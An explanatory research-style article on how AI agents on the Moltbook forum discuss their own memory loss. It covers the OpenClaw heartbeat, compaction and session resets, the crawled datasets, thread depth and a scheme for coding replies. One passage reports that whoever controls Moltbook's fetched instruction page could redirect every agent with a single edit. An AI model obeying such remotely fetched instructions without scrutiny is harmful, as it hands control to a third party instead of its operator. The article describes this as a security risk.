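# How AI agents' discussions of their own memory loss develop, and what sets their tone

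## Moltbook, its agents and what they forget

AI agents that post on public forums often write about losing their memory, and other agents reply. An agent is a language model run by software that lets it open web pages, save files or submit comments without a person typing each command. Its operator is the person who sets it up, writes its instructions and can tell it what to post. The best-documented exchanges about memory loss come from Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 and allows only agents to post. Some of these exchanges sound distressed and others serene, but no research on the forum shows whether the agents feel anything when they write them.

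### The forum

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. The site works much like Reddit. An agent publishes a post, with a title and a body, in one of many topic groups called submolts, such as "general", "philosophy" and "todayilearned". Other agents comment on the post or reply to one another's comments. A reply to the post itself has depth 1, and a reply to a depth-1 reply has depth 2. Agents also vote posts up or down. Votes count toward the author's running score, called karma, and a leaderboard shows the high scorers. An agent can sort its feed by hot, new, top or rising, and its choice affects which posts it sees.

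People can read the site in a browser, but posting goes through an API, an interface that lets programs send commands to a service. Spinner and Illingworth, who built a small monitoring bot, describe the sign-up in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*. The program sends Moltbook a name and a description, and Moltbook returns a secret key, a claim link and a verification code. The operator then posts the code on X to prove control of the agent. After that, anyone with the key can publish, including a person. In February 2026 Moltbook added a reverse CAPTCHA, a garbled puzzle that a language model solves faster than a human can, but a human can still pass the puzzle to a model. Spinner and Illingworth also note that the API keeps no connection open between visits, so an agent is on Moltbook only for the seconds when its software is sending a request.

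Moltbook grew quickly, then activity fell. Its home page listed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts on 30 January. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.4 million posts and 11.7 million comments within three weeks of launch. In its 23-day sample of the 100 largest submolts, the number of active agents peaked at 12,029 on 31 January, and daily posts peaked at 44,566 on 7 February before dropping sharply. A later count in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

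Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and took its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Neither side disclosed the price. Meta let existing users keep using the site, possibly only temporarily, according to Dada's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*.

Moltbook was still running in the autumn. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by a Brazilian business magazine, collected 24,538 posts and 74,599 comments from the API on 1 October. On that day the site claimed more than 33,000 submolts and 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) had a verified link to a human. But ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the viral phase, and 80% of recent posts were in "general". Posts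 with terms for consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% of the sample to 1.1%, while posts on agent engineering rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. So the reflective writing that made the site famous dates mostly from its early weeks. However, counting consciousness terms is a poor way to measure posts about memory, since a post on how to stop losing one's notes could easily fall under engineering.

### One heartbeat, step by step

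Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, developer Peter Steinberger's open-source assistant program, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It connects a language model to the operator's messaging apps, files and tools. To enrol an agent, the operator sends it a link to a "skill" file on Moltbook's site, a page of written instructions for a new ability. The agent then saves several Moltbook files to disk, registers an account and adds an entry to its own list of periodic tasks. Two days after Moltbook's launch, the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the entry in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). The entry requires the agent to fetch a page of instructions from moltbook.com and follow it whenever four hours have passed since the last check. Exame found that by October, Moltbook's documentation recommended a visit every 30 minutes.

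This timed cycle is called the heartbeat. What happens in it depends on the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text outside the window has no effect on what the model writes. The model does not change between conversations, so an agent can use information from the day before only if that information is in its current window.

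Dube and colleagues measured what filled the context window of Corvus, a representative agent running on an OpenClaw release from early February 2026. The sequence below combines their measurements with OpenClaw's documentation.

1. The timer fires. The default interval in OpenClaw's heartbeat documentation is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. OpenClaw then sends the model a fixed prompt to read the task list in a file named HEARTBEAT.md and follow it. If nothing needs doing, the model returns a stock acknowledgement and the cycle stops there.
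2. OpenClaw fills the window with standing text. For Corvus this came to about 9,600 tokens of system prompt, 8,000 of tool descriptions and 3,430 of configuration files. The configuration files include the identity and memory files: SOUL.md for character, IDENTITY.md for name and persona, USER.md for facts about the operator, and MEMORY.md for long-term notes. A record of the agent's dealings with Moltbook took up a further 3,750 tokens.
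3. The agent fetches Moltbook's instructions, about 500 tokens. They include "upvote generously" and "leave thoughtful comments", and they rank responding to others first and writing new posts last. Because every agent downloads the page afresh, whoever controls it can change the behaviour of all of them with one edit, a risk that Willison raised at once.
4. The agent requests the feed. Posts and comments arrive as text in the window, and anything past 4,000 characters in a single result is cut off.
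5. The model writes a reply in one pass, from everything then in the window. The standing text comes to roughly 25,300 tokens, so a post of 200 tokens makes up less than 0.8% of what the model has in front of it.
6. The cycle closes. If the agent has written a note to one of its files, the note stays on disk.

The sources differ on what happens to the rest of the window at step 6. Dube and colleagues describe a session whose contents disappear after each cycle, and they call the result "goldfish-horizon cognition". According to OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026, the heartbeat runs by default in the agent's main session, the same rolling conversation in which the operator gives it work, with the history attached. Operators can switch on a fresh session for every heartbeat, mainly to save money, since it cuts a run from about 100,000 tokens to a few thousand. The developers' documentation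 is the better authority on the default, although it dates from two months after the release that Dube and colleagues examined. Under that default, a gloomy post that an agent read at noon can still be in its window at half past twelve. In both accounts, nothing from the feed reaches the memory files unless the agent writes it there.

### What survives and what is lost

A session is one continuous conversation with its own transcript. According to OpenClaw's documentation for a late February 2026 release, a new session began by default at 4:00 AM local time. This was still the default in July, but OpenClaw later dropped it. Under the newer rules in OpenClaw's *Session management*, a session continues until the operator types a reset command or opts into scheduled resets. Posts from Moltbook's first months about "waking up" each morning with nothing therefore match how the software behaved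 at the time, at least for agents on default settings.

A long session runs into a different limit, because the transcript eventually fills the context window. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with a short summary and leaving recent messages unchanged. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the agent first receives a reminder to save important notes. Both events remove text from the model's reach, but in different amounts.

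| | Compaction | End of a session |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | The window is nearly full | A reset command or a timetable |
| Older conversation | A short summary takes its place | Leaves the window entirely |
| Recent messages | Stay word for word | Leave the window entirely |
| Identity and memory files | Stay in place | Load again at the start |
| Full transcript | Stays on disk, outside the window | Stays on disk, outside the window |

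When a session ends, only the files carry over into the new window. According to OpenClaw's page on memory, the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, USER.md holds the operator's preferences, and dated daily notes hold running observations. When the operator starts a new session by command, the notes for that day and the day before load automatically. Older notes remain on disk, where the agent can look them up if something prompts it to. In the release that Dube and colleagues studied, OpenClaw shortened any configuration file longer than 20,000 characters before loading it.

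An agent therefore forgets selectively. If it noted "operator prefers short emails", it keeps that fact but loses the conversation in which the preference came up. It also loses any exchange on Moltbook that it did not write down, although its own posts and the replies to them remain public on the site. Compaction causes patchier loss, because the agent continues the same conversation from a summary that may omit a detail it needs.

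### Why forgetting is a ready subject

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default text for a new agent's character file, explains the agent's memory loss to it. The template opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." A later section, "Continuity", says "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files _are_ your memory." It instructs the agent to read and update the files because "They're how you persist." Dube and colleagues quote almost the same sentence from the release of 4 February 2026, so the wording was in place no later than a week after Moltbook opened.

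The passage describes the software accurately, but it speaks of waking, memory and persistence, in a file called a soul, when it could have just listed the documents that load at the start of a session. An agent on the default template has that text in its context window whenever it opens Moltbook, close to an instruction to leave thoughtful comments. Dube and colleagues argue that such premises are a main cause of the existential talk on the site, though there are other explanations. Operators can also rewrite the file, and the template invites the agent to do so too, so not every agent on Moltbook works from the same text.

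Dube and colleagues list memory systems among the highest-volume topics in their sample, along with introductions and consciousness. Topics in which agents discuss their own identity, capabilities or experiences made up 10.4% of all topics but 21.3% of posts. These figures cover the platform at large, and no study appears to have followed posts about forgetting and their replies separately.

One of the earliest and most popular examples is a post in Chinese described in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blogger's selection from the site's first days. It was then the second most upvoted post on the site. Its author complains of context compression, also called compaction, and calls it "embarrassing" to keep forgetting things. The agent had registered a duplicate Moltbook account after losing track of the first. It also shares some coping methods and asks whether other agents have found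 better ones, so a reply could take up either the complaint or the request for technical help. Other posts leave less room for practical advice, such as one quoted by Dube and colleagues whose author writes that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember".

A memory thread is a post about forgetting, context loss or discontinuity, together with its replies. Its tone can develop in three ways. In escalation, replies express more distress than the text they answer, for instance by calling each reset a death. In equanimity, replies accept the memory loss and give a reason, perhaps that the notes keep whatever the next session will need. In ritual consolation, replies offer comfort in stock wording that would fit any other memory post. Researchers and observers have proposed three causes for these tones. The first is imitation, in which agents pick up the tone of the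 posts and replies in their context windows. The second is ranking, in which votes and feed order put some tones in front of more agents than others. The third is seeding, in which an operator shapes what an agent posts through its files, a prompt or dictated text. Astral Codex Ten expects seeding to range from operators who let the agent post about whatever it wants to operators who supply the exact words.

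## Collecting memory threads and finding how deep they run

No public dataset contains only memory threads, so a researcher who wants to know whether these threads turn distressed, calm or formulaic has to pick them out of a general collection of Moltbook posts. The choice of collection and the selection method both affect the answer, because collections give different comment totals for the site and selection methods identify different posts as being about memory.

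### The public collections

Four collections are large enough to be useful. The research centre SimulaMet publishes the Moltbook Observatory Archive, a running record of the site. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) released a crawl of the site's first 12 days in *The Moltbook Files*. Their program paged through all three public feeds (Top, New and Discussed) to the end, then opened each post and copied the comments. They masked email addresses, passwords and similar details but kept the identifier of each comment's parent, which is needed to rebuild threads.

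Dube and colleagues built their corpus to study what agents talk about and why. Every six hours from 27 January to 18 February, they requested posts and comments from the 100 largest submolts through the API. The topic and emotion analyses cover only the texts that a language-identification model classed as English (80.1% of posts and 85.6% of comments). Software grouped the texts by topic, gave each an emotion label and marked comments with little content. It also measured how close each comment's meaning was to the post and to the comment it answered. Three reviewers checked the labels on 200 posts, and two checked 200 comments. One analyst also coded 300 posts by hand, with a language model checking for consistency. Nobody compared the marking of low-content comments with human judgement, so it should be checked before it is used to count ritual consolation.

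De Marzo, Marin and Garcia have the largest collection, and their October 2026 revision covers the site's first eight months. Their crawler polled the API for new posts, then fetched each post's comments.

| Collection | Dates (2026) | Posts | Comments | Comments per post | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory Archive, as Brach and colleagues list it | Rolling | 2.73 million | 1.34 million | 0.5 | 41.7 hours of comments missing in the first week |
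| Dube and colleagues | 27 January to 18 February | 361,605 | 2,828,465 | 7.8 | Smaller submolts left out |
| Moltbook Files | 27 January to 7 February | 232,497 | 2,202,950 | 9.5 | Deleted and moderated posts absent |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January to 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 4.7 | About 85% of new posts caught live from June; some large threads incomplete |

### Why the comment counts disagree

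The number of comments per post varies almost twentyfold between these collections. Much of the variation probably comes from the API's limit on comments per request, which De Marzo, Marin and Garcia report is 100 (1,000 in the site's first days). A program that makes one request per post therefore stores 100 comments from a thread of 5,000. The three researchers' crawler requests further pages until it has assembled the thread, but they guarantee completeness only for threads with fewer than 100 comments. Just 0.49% of posts have 100 or more comments, but those posts hold about 62% of all comments. By a rough calculation from these figures, a crawler that kept only the first 100 comments on each post would miss about half of the comments on the site.

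The Moltbook Files may have lost comments in this way. Brach and colleagues report 56.7 comments per post in "general", the submolt with 157,977 of their posts. That implies about 9 million comments, four times as many as their whole dataset contains. The higher figure presumably comes from the total that Moltbook reports with each post, and the lower one from the comments stored. Dube and colleagues also hold only about a quarter of the comments they report for the whole site, though part of that gap comes from leaving out smaller submolts. Both teams describe their comment trees as full. Users can check this by comparing the stored comments under each post with the total that the API reports for it.

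The Observatory Archive is missing comments. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found that its comments stop on the morning of 31 January and resume early on 2 February, although it has 38,166 posts from that interval. Eziz's first-week copy has 119,677 posts and 223,317 comments. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, used another snapshot from the same week, with 122,438 posts but more than 516,000 comments and replies. One gap of under two days cannot explain the archive's ratio of 0.5 comments per post over several months, so it probably misses comments at other times too. The archive is reasonable for finding memory posts but poor for studying the replies to them.

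Spam, by contrast, inflates the comment counts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia identified 33,578 posts that bots had flooded, often with a suspiciously round number of comments such as 505 or 1,005. These posts make up 0.8% of the total but hold about 10 million comments, half of all those stored. The filter drops a post if fewer than 50% of its comments have unique text, or if fewer than 20% come from unique authors. This works for most purposes but is risky here, because a memory thread in which many agents paste the same consoling sentence could fail the first test. Anyone studying ritual consolation should read the excluded memory posts before discarding them.

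### Picking out the memory threads

The simplest way to collect memory threads is a keyword search. Useful terms include the vocabulary of the agents' own software ("compaction", "context window", "MEMORY.md", "session") and ordinary words such as "forget", "remember" and "wake up". In *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, Wieczorek (2026) sent nine science-related terms to Moltbook's search API, gathered 357 matching posts, and then used an automated browser to copy the 2,526 replies from the posts' pages. A search for memory terms could follow the same steps.

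Keyword searches return irrelevant posts and miss relevant ones. The word "memory" also appears in posts about computer hardware and in advertisements for storage tools. Li and colleagues quote an agent that writes "Every morning I wake up with no memories and check my own diary", which a search for the exact word "memory" would miss. English keywords also miss posts in other languages, including one of the most upvoted early posts on compaction, which was in Chinese.

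The other method is topic modelling, in which software groups texts by meaning and a person then names the groups. Most Moltbook researchers use a program called BERTopic, which works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A second algorithm shortens the lists while trying to keep similar texts close together.
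3. A clustering algorithm divides the texts into groups.
4. The program lists the words that are most typical of each group, and the researcher reads these along with some sample texts to give the group a label.

A topic model can find a post that describes forgetting without using the expected words. But as Wieczorek explains, BERTopic gives each text a single topic, tends to produce one huge cluster and many small ones, and often leaves a large share of texts in no group. Assigning a single topic is a particular problem for memory posts, which often mix engineering with reflection. Li and colleagues quote an agent that built a task system "to survive context overflow" and concludes that memory is "who you are". They use it to illustrate their theme on code infrastructure, so a researcher who collected only the consciousness theme would miss posts like it.

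It makes sense to use both methods, combine the results and check them by hand. Precision is the share of selected posts that concern memory loss, and recall is the share of all memory-loss posts that the selection caught. Reading a random sample of the selected posts is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall also requires reading a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose the two methods together select 10,000 of 200,000 posts, and 80% of a sample of the selected posts are relevant, which suggests 8,000 relevant posts. If 5 of 500 sampled rejected posts are also relevant, then the selection missed about 1,900 relevant posts among the 190,000 it rejected. Recall is then 8,000 divided by 9,900, or 81%. This estimate is rough because the second sample contains only five relevant posts, so a larger one would be better.

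Duplicate posts need to be dealt with first. Brach and colleagues found that about 16% of the post embeddings in their data were exact copies, which they attributed to agents posting from templates. A template about waking up without memories could otherwise count as hundreds of separate threads.

### How common the theme is

The most widely applicable figure comes from Li and colleagues, who analysed 106,136 English posts from the first week. They divided the posts into 150 clusters, labelled each cluster by hand and merged the labels into six themes. The largest theme, on consciousness and agents' identity, contains 32,759 posts, or 30.87%. Many of these concern continuity between sessions, but the theme also covers whether agents are sentient, have free will and can choose their own names. They ran the model on titles alone, so a post with a vague title and a body about forgetting could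 have ended up in any theme. The figure therefore covers more than memory loss but leaves out some memory posts, including those in the code theme (21.99% of posts).

The result depends heavily on the method. Exame's keyword count for the viral phase gave less than a fifth of the share Li and colleagues found with topic clusters, though the two samples also differ.

Memory is also a prominent subject in other topic models. Brach and colleagues ran BERTopic on the text of posts longer than 50 characters and found a separate topic for memory and session continuity, with "memory", "context" and "files" as its typical words. The topic is among the 16 most prominent of more than 60, but they report no percentage for it.

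Wieczorek collected posts with terms such as "experiment" and "theory", yet his first model run put 2,752 chunks of text into one cluster, which he labelled as the persistence of agents' identity and memory. He reports 3,167 chunks in total, but the cluster sizes in his table add up to more than that, so the cluster's share of the total is uncertain. The label overstates how much of the cluster is about memory. When he ran the model again on this cluster alone, it split into 42 smaller topics, including quantum theory, Chinese literature and the philosophy of mind. One of the topics that does concern memory, on the relation between agents' memory structures and their identity, had just 101 chunks. His study is good evidence that agents bring up their own nature when the subject is science, but weak evidence of how often they write about forgetting.

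### How deep the threads run

Almost all comments on Moltbook answer the post directly. In the corpus of Dube and colleagues, 94.7% of comments are at depth 1, meaning they reply to the post itself. Another 5.2% are at depth 2 and 0.08% go deeper, though a few chains are very long, one reaching depth 48. Li and colleagues counted 496,921 comments on posts and only 19,580 replies to comments. Brach and colleagues cite earlier research that found roughly 60% of Reddit comments answer the post directly. In their own dataset, they number direct replies as depth 0, so its depths must be increased by one before it is combined with a collection that starts at depth 1.

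Eziz used the Observatory Archive to calculate how many direct replies posts and comments received at each depth. Posts with at least one comment received 5.57 on average, depth-1 comments 0.153 and depth-2 comments 0.008. Of the 162,430 pairs of agents in which one replied to the other within a thread, only 1,621 (1.0%) had replies in both directions.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found deeper threads than Dube and colleagues did. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, the median maximum depth was 3, and only 13.2% consisted entirely of direct replies. Part of the difference arises because maximum depth depends only on a thread's deepest comment. A thread with 46 direct replies, three replies at depth 2 and one at depth 3 has a maximum depth of 3, although 92% of its comments answer the post. The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, because comments at depth 3 or deeper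 are so rare in the corpus of Dube and colleagues that few of its threads can reach that depth. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's collection runs to October and excludes small discussions, and they note that the distribution of depths changed after the launch. Nested replies probably became more common over time, so depth figures from February may understate the nesting in a memory thread from the summer.

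Even in the longer record, discussions widen much more than they deepen as they gain comments. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia define a discussion's width as the largest number of comments at any one depth. They found that width grows roughly as the number of comments to the power of 1.1, and depth as the number of comments to the power of 0.1. A discussion with ten times as many comments is therefore about 12.6 times as wide but only 1.26 times as deep.

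### How quickly a comment's chance of a reply fades

Eziz summarised how quickly comments go stale with an interaction half-life, the time it takes for a comment's chance of getting a reply to fall by half. He assumes that the rate at which a comment attracts its first direct reply falls exponentially with its age *s*:

rate(*s*) = α · e^(−β*s*)

Here α is the rate at the moment the comment appears, and β sets how fast it falls. The rate halves when e^(−β*h*) = 1/2, and solving for *h* gives the half-life:

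*h* = ln 2 / β ≈ 0.693 / β

For all comments in the first week, the estimated half-life of the reply rate is 0.691 minutes, or about 41 seconds, so a five-minute-old comment attracts replies at less than 1% of its initial rate. In submolts on philosophy and similar subjects, the half-life is 7.768 minutes.

The half-life describes only replies to comments, not replies to the post, so it is not the lifetime of a thread. Eziz treats it as a secondary measure because the exponential curve fits the timing badly. The fitted curve puts the median wait for a reply at about 40 seconds, while the observed median was 4.55 seconds. The philosophy estimate is even less reliable. Only 1.80% of the 5,831 comments in that group received a reply, or about 105 replies, and a tenth of those took more than 47 minutes. Such late replies should be much rarer with a half-life under eight minutes.

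The more reliable finding is that most comments got no reply. Within the observed week, 9.6% received one, compared with 36.2% in a small sample from six technical forums on Reddit. When a reply came, it came within 30 seconds in 88% of cases. Agents that check the site every few hours would be unlikely to produce that pattern by themselves, and Eziz found only a very weak four-hour rhythm in the comments. He suggests that feed ranking, posting limits or agents that run in batches could also explain the timing.

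Posts themselves stay active for longer. Brach and colleagues found a median wait of 34.2 seconds for the first comment, but a mean of about 1.4 hours, because some posts wait a very long time. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the number of comments a post gains in each half-hour falls roughly in inverse proportion to its age, so a ten-hour-old post receives comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Most posts go quiet within a few hours, but a few keep attracting comments for days. A researcher who copies a thread on the day it appears will therefore miss its late replies. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed each post for 30 days to measure how long activity lasts, which is a sensible window for memory threads too.

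### Why deep replies look more coherent

Dube and colleagues found that comments deeper in a thread were, on average, more similar to the original post. They compared the embeddings of each comment and the post using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. The average similarity was 0.230 at depth 1, 0.288 at depth 2 and 0.335 at depth 3. But similarity to the comment directly above fell from 0.477 at depth 2 to 0.433 at depth 3.

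They attribute the rise to survivorship. A depth-3 comment exists only if somebody replied to the depth-1 comment and somebody else then replied to that reply. Advertisements and off-topic remarks seldom get that far, so they lower the average at depth 1 and mostly disappear from the deeper levels. The average can then rise even if no conversation becomes more focused. To test this, one can compare comments at depths 1, 2 and 3 using only the chains that reach depth 3. If the rise disappears, survivorship accounts for it.

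The same effect could mislead someone studying tone. Suppose a memory post receives 50 distressed and 50 calm replies. Other agents then answer one of the distressed replies and five of the calm ones, once each and in the same tone as the reply. The share of calm comments rises from 50% at depth 1 to 83% at depth 2, although no agent has calmed another down. A fair comparison is between each reply and the comment it answers.

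### Where the tone forms

Nobody has published depth figures for memory threads, but the platform-wide shares give a rough idea. If 1,000 memory threads followed the pattern in Dube and colleagues' corpus, they would contain about 7,800 comments, of which about 7,400 would reply directly to the post. Around 400 would reply to those comments (depth 2), and only about six would go deeper. Long exchanges in which agents talk each other into despair or acceptance would be too rare to affect the overall tone much, at least in the early months. Most of the tone would come from the direct replies, which agents write in parallel.

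These first replies may not be independent, because an agent can read a post's existing comments before writing its own. The tenth agent to answer may have nine earlier replies in its context window, and it can pick up their tone even though it replies directly to the post, at depth 1. A reply tree does not show this influence, so the sample has to include the exact time of each first reply to establish at least which comments the agent could have read.

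## Sorting replies into despair, calm, ritual comfort and practical advice

To find out whether memory threads move toward despair or calm, a researcher has to label every reply by the same rules. The labels need to cover practical advice and the occasional rebuff as well as despair, calm and ritual comfort. A reply that suggests a better file layout, for example, expresses neither despair nor comfort, and counting it as either would distort the results.

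### Five codes and their tests

A coder should always read a reply next to the text it answers, because escalation can't be recognised from the reply alone. The table gives a test for each code and an invented reply to the same invented complaint, "After compaction I forgot my operator's name."

| Code | Test | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Does the reply describe a worse loss or stronger distress than the text above it? | "The one who knew that name is dead." |
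| Equanimity | Does the reply accept the loss and give a reason that fits it? | "You lost the name, but your notes on how they like to work are intact." |
| Ritual consolation | Does the reply offer comfort that could stand under another memory post unchanged? | "You are not alone. We are all still becoming." |
| Practical advice | Does the reply name a step that the author could carry out? | "Put the name on the first line of USER.md." |
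| Rebuff | Does the reply reject the complaint as not worth making? | "Nobody here needs to hear this. Go and build something." |

When a reply fits two categories, the coder records a main code for the one that takes up most of the reply and a second code for the other.

Calm replies and ritual comfort are easy to confuse because both reassure the post's author. A coder can separate them by striking out the comforting phrases and checking whether a claim about the loss remains. "Your notes are intact" would remain, because the author could dispute it if the notes were missing, but "You are not alone" would be struck out. Rebuffs can also resemble calm replies, since both may tell the author to stop worrying, but a rebuff treats the subject as a waste of time instead of explaining why the loss is bearable.

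The vocabulary of practical advice can be misleading. Li and colleagues found agents that described timed tasks as protection against dormancy and better memory files as a way to survive resets. A reply that recommends such a file is still practical advice, even if it mentions survival, because the post's author can act on it.

Replies that fit none of the five codes go into a sixth group. Most will be advertisements or off-topic remarks, but some repeat the original poster's distress at the same strength. For example, outside the memory threads, an agent named DuckBot posted that a day on Moltbook had left it exhausted, and another agent, Dominus, replied that it "just had the same experience". Coders should mark such echoes separately from spam, since they show that distress continued without growing.

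Dube and colleagues used a different list for pairs in which their software had labelled the post fearful and the comment joyful. They had a language model sort these pairs into eight groups, including reassurance, stock praise, changes of subject and disagreement. The list suits their purpose, but it has no group for practical advice, and its "reassurance" group would combine calm replies with some ritual comfort.

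Two people should code the same sample independently to show whether the tests work. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be low even when coders usually agree, if most replies fall into one category. Suppose two coders each label 90% of replies as ritual consolation and agree on 86 replies out of 100. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22. Dube and colleagues found this effect when two reviewers judged whether each comment's assigned theme was appropriate. Kappa was only 0.07, largely because nearly all the themes were appropriate. Ritual consolation may turn out to be very common in memory threads, so a study of them should report both raw agreement and kappa.

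Tone is hard to code even without that problem. When the same two reviewers chose one of seven emotions for each comment, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27), even though both have graduate training in computational social science. A coding scheme for memory replies will probably need several rounds of testing and rewriting before coders agree.

### The documented threads

Published accounts of memory threads mostly reproduce the post and leave out the replies. The fullest account of replies concerns the Chinese post on the embarrassment of context compression, whose author asked other agents for better methods. *How Agents Are Solving the Memory Problem* (Specter, 2026) names the author as XiaoZhuang and lists methods from the thread, all of which count as practical advice. Agents kept a dated log file and wrote to it as things happened, in case compaction removed an event before they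 could reconstruct it. They also saved lasting facts in MEMORY.md, wrote down anything important before continuing, and used heartbeats to review their notes.

Specter writes as an agent, for a site that seems to be staffed by agents, so the article is a weak source. It is also a how-to guide, so Specter had good reason to pick out the replies that contained methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a better source, confirms that some commenters on the popular memory discussions proposed technical solutions, but does not give a number.

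Specter also quotes a commenter who wrote "Our memory files aren't just logs. They're proof we existed." This reply sounds like equanimity but is better coded as ritual consolation, because it would fit under almost any post that mentions memory files and does not address the duplicate account or the forgotten conversations that XiaoZhuang described. According to Astral Codex Ten, the comments on this post were evenly split between Chinese and English, plus one in Indonesian, so coders who work only in English would miss about half of the thread.

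Several other posts appear in *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026). Lewis, a philosopher, defines autoreflection as a property of systems that can observe their situation, describe their own architecture, draw conclusions about their state from that description, and act on the results. The definition doesn't address whether such a system is conscious. Lewis tests it on three Moltbook agents whose timing rules out a person typing each message. One agent, Ronin, published 522 posts and comments in ten days, 34 of which came less than a second after the one before. This shows that software published them, but an operator could still have set the subject.

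Lewis argues that agents often use philosophical language to work on engineering problems, and Ronin's posts support this. "Every summary is a funeral" compares ways of storing memories and concludes that an agent chooses its identity when it chooses what to keep, though the title suggests despair. In a follow-up comment, Ronin advises agents to decide what to keep before the context window fills. This is practical advice, but a count of how others responded should exclude it because Ronin also wrote the post. An earlier post, "You are what you write down", is more direct: "The fix isn't philosophy; it's better file management." That post combines practical advice with calm, since Ronin adds that reading its logs tells it who it is.

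In a third post, "You aren't a chat window. You're an Asset.", Ronin addresses agents in the "general" submolt that write about feeling they die whenever the window closes. Ronin tells them to "zoom out" and says that after a wipe "you don't disappear — you just de-fragment", because the files remain. The main code is equanimity, with a slight rebuff in the tone. The comparison is comforting but not very accurate, because defragmenting a disk rearranges data without losing any, whereas the end of a session removes the whole conversation from the window. Coders should still label the post equanimity, because the code describes the attitude and the reason offered, even if the reason is wrong. They should also include posts like this when they study replies, because Ronin answered other agents' distress in a separate post that does not appear in their reply trees.

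The clearest rebuff also comes from Ronin, in the founding post of m/guild, a submolt for builders. One rule there is "No metaphysics", followed by "We don't care if you feel sad about your context window." This is a general rule, so it is an example of a rebuff but not evidence of how often agents rebuff one another. Lewis includes no replies from other agents to Ronin's posts.

One exchange in *Autoreflection* does include a reply from another agent. In "The Isnad of the Soul" (5 February), Kindred_Stardust asks how an agent can know that nobody has tampered with its memory files. An isnad is the chain of people who passed on a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, which Islamic scholars examine link by link to judge whether the saying is authentic. Kindred_Stardust's answer is the bond between an agent and its human. Another agent, eudaemon_0, replies that this is "exactly right", because jokes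 and shared moments that never entered a file are impossible to forge. It also worries that the human might forget or change, which it says "keeps me up".

eudaemon_0's reply accepts the post's answer and gives a reason for it, so its main code is equanimity. Its second code is escalation, because it raises a danger that Kindred_Stardust had not mentioned. It isn't ritual consolation, because it depends on the post's argument about chains of witnesses. But it is poor evidence of how other agents would respond. Kindred_Stardust had credited eudaemon_0 with the idea, which made agreement likely, and eudaemon_0 was exceptionally active, with 6,224 comments in eleven days.

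Changing models can raise the same questions as losing memory. Dube and colleagues reproduce "The Same River Twice", a post by an agent that had just switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5. The agent compares itself to water that takes the shape of its banks and concludes that it continues as a pattern, so the post counts as calm. Astral Codex Ten describes what appears to be the same post and says the first comment, from an agent that reminds an Indonesian family to pray, offered an Islamic perspective. The blog doesn't quote the comment, so it remains unclassified.

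The most distressed of the documented posts come from an agent named Rosa. *Moltbook Anatomy*, altsoph's exploration of about 24,000 posts from 30 January, reports that Rosa published nearly identical texts every few hours, including one titled "Every 30 Minutes, I Die". In these posts Rosa describes the end of a session as death, then reads MEMORY.md, cannot prove that it is the same Rosa, and finishes with "That's enough." Because of that ending, a coder should code the posts for both distress and acceptance, and judge each reply against both.

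In another post, "Follow Me Back", Rosa proposes that agents remember each other: "When you die and resurrect, I'll remember you." As a reply, this would count as ritual comfort, because it would suit any agent that feared forgetting. It is also a request for followers. Rosa can keep the promise only if it records the other agents in its files or finds them again on the site. altsoph's account includes only Rosa's posts, with no replies.

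Many of the missing replies should be recoverable. Lewis used a public dataset by Xirui Li, which has 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments from 27 January to 8 February. It includes a file that preserves thread structure. *Autoreflection* gives the identifier of each post it quotes, so a researcher can look up the comments under Ronin's three posts and classify them. Rosa's posts are from the same period, and a search for their titles should find any copies in the dataset.

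### Labelling a whole thread

A thread's dominant code is the one assigned to more than half of its coded replies. If no code passes half, the thread is mixed. The researcher should exclude spam from the total but report its share, and should count each agent only once per thread so that a single busy account cannot decide the label.

The second measurement is how much the replies differ. A simple index is the chance that two replies, drawn at random with replacement, have different codes:

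*D* = 1 − (sum of the squared share of each code)

If five of a thread's ten replies give practical advice, two are equanimous, two are ritual consolation and one is a rebuff, *D* is 1 − (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.66. If nine are ritual consolation and one is an escalation, *D* is 0.18. The highest possible value with five codes is 0.80. A low *D* suggests formulaic comfort when ritual consolation is the most common code. A high *D* means that no single tone describes the thread.

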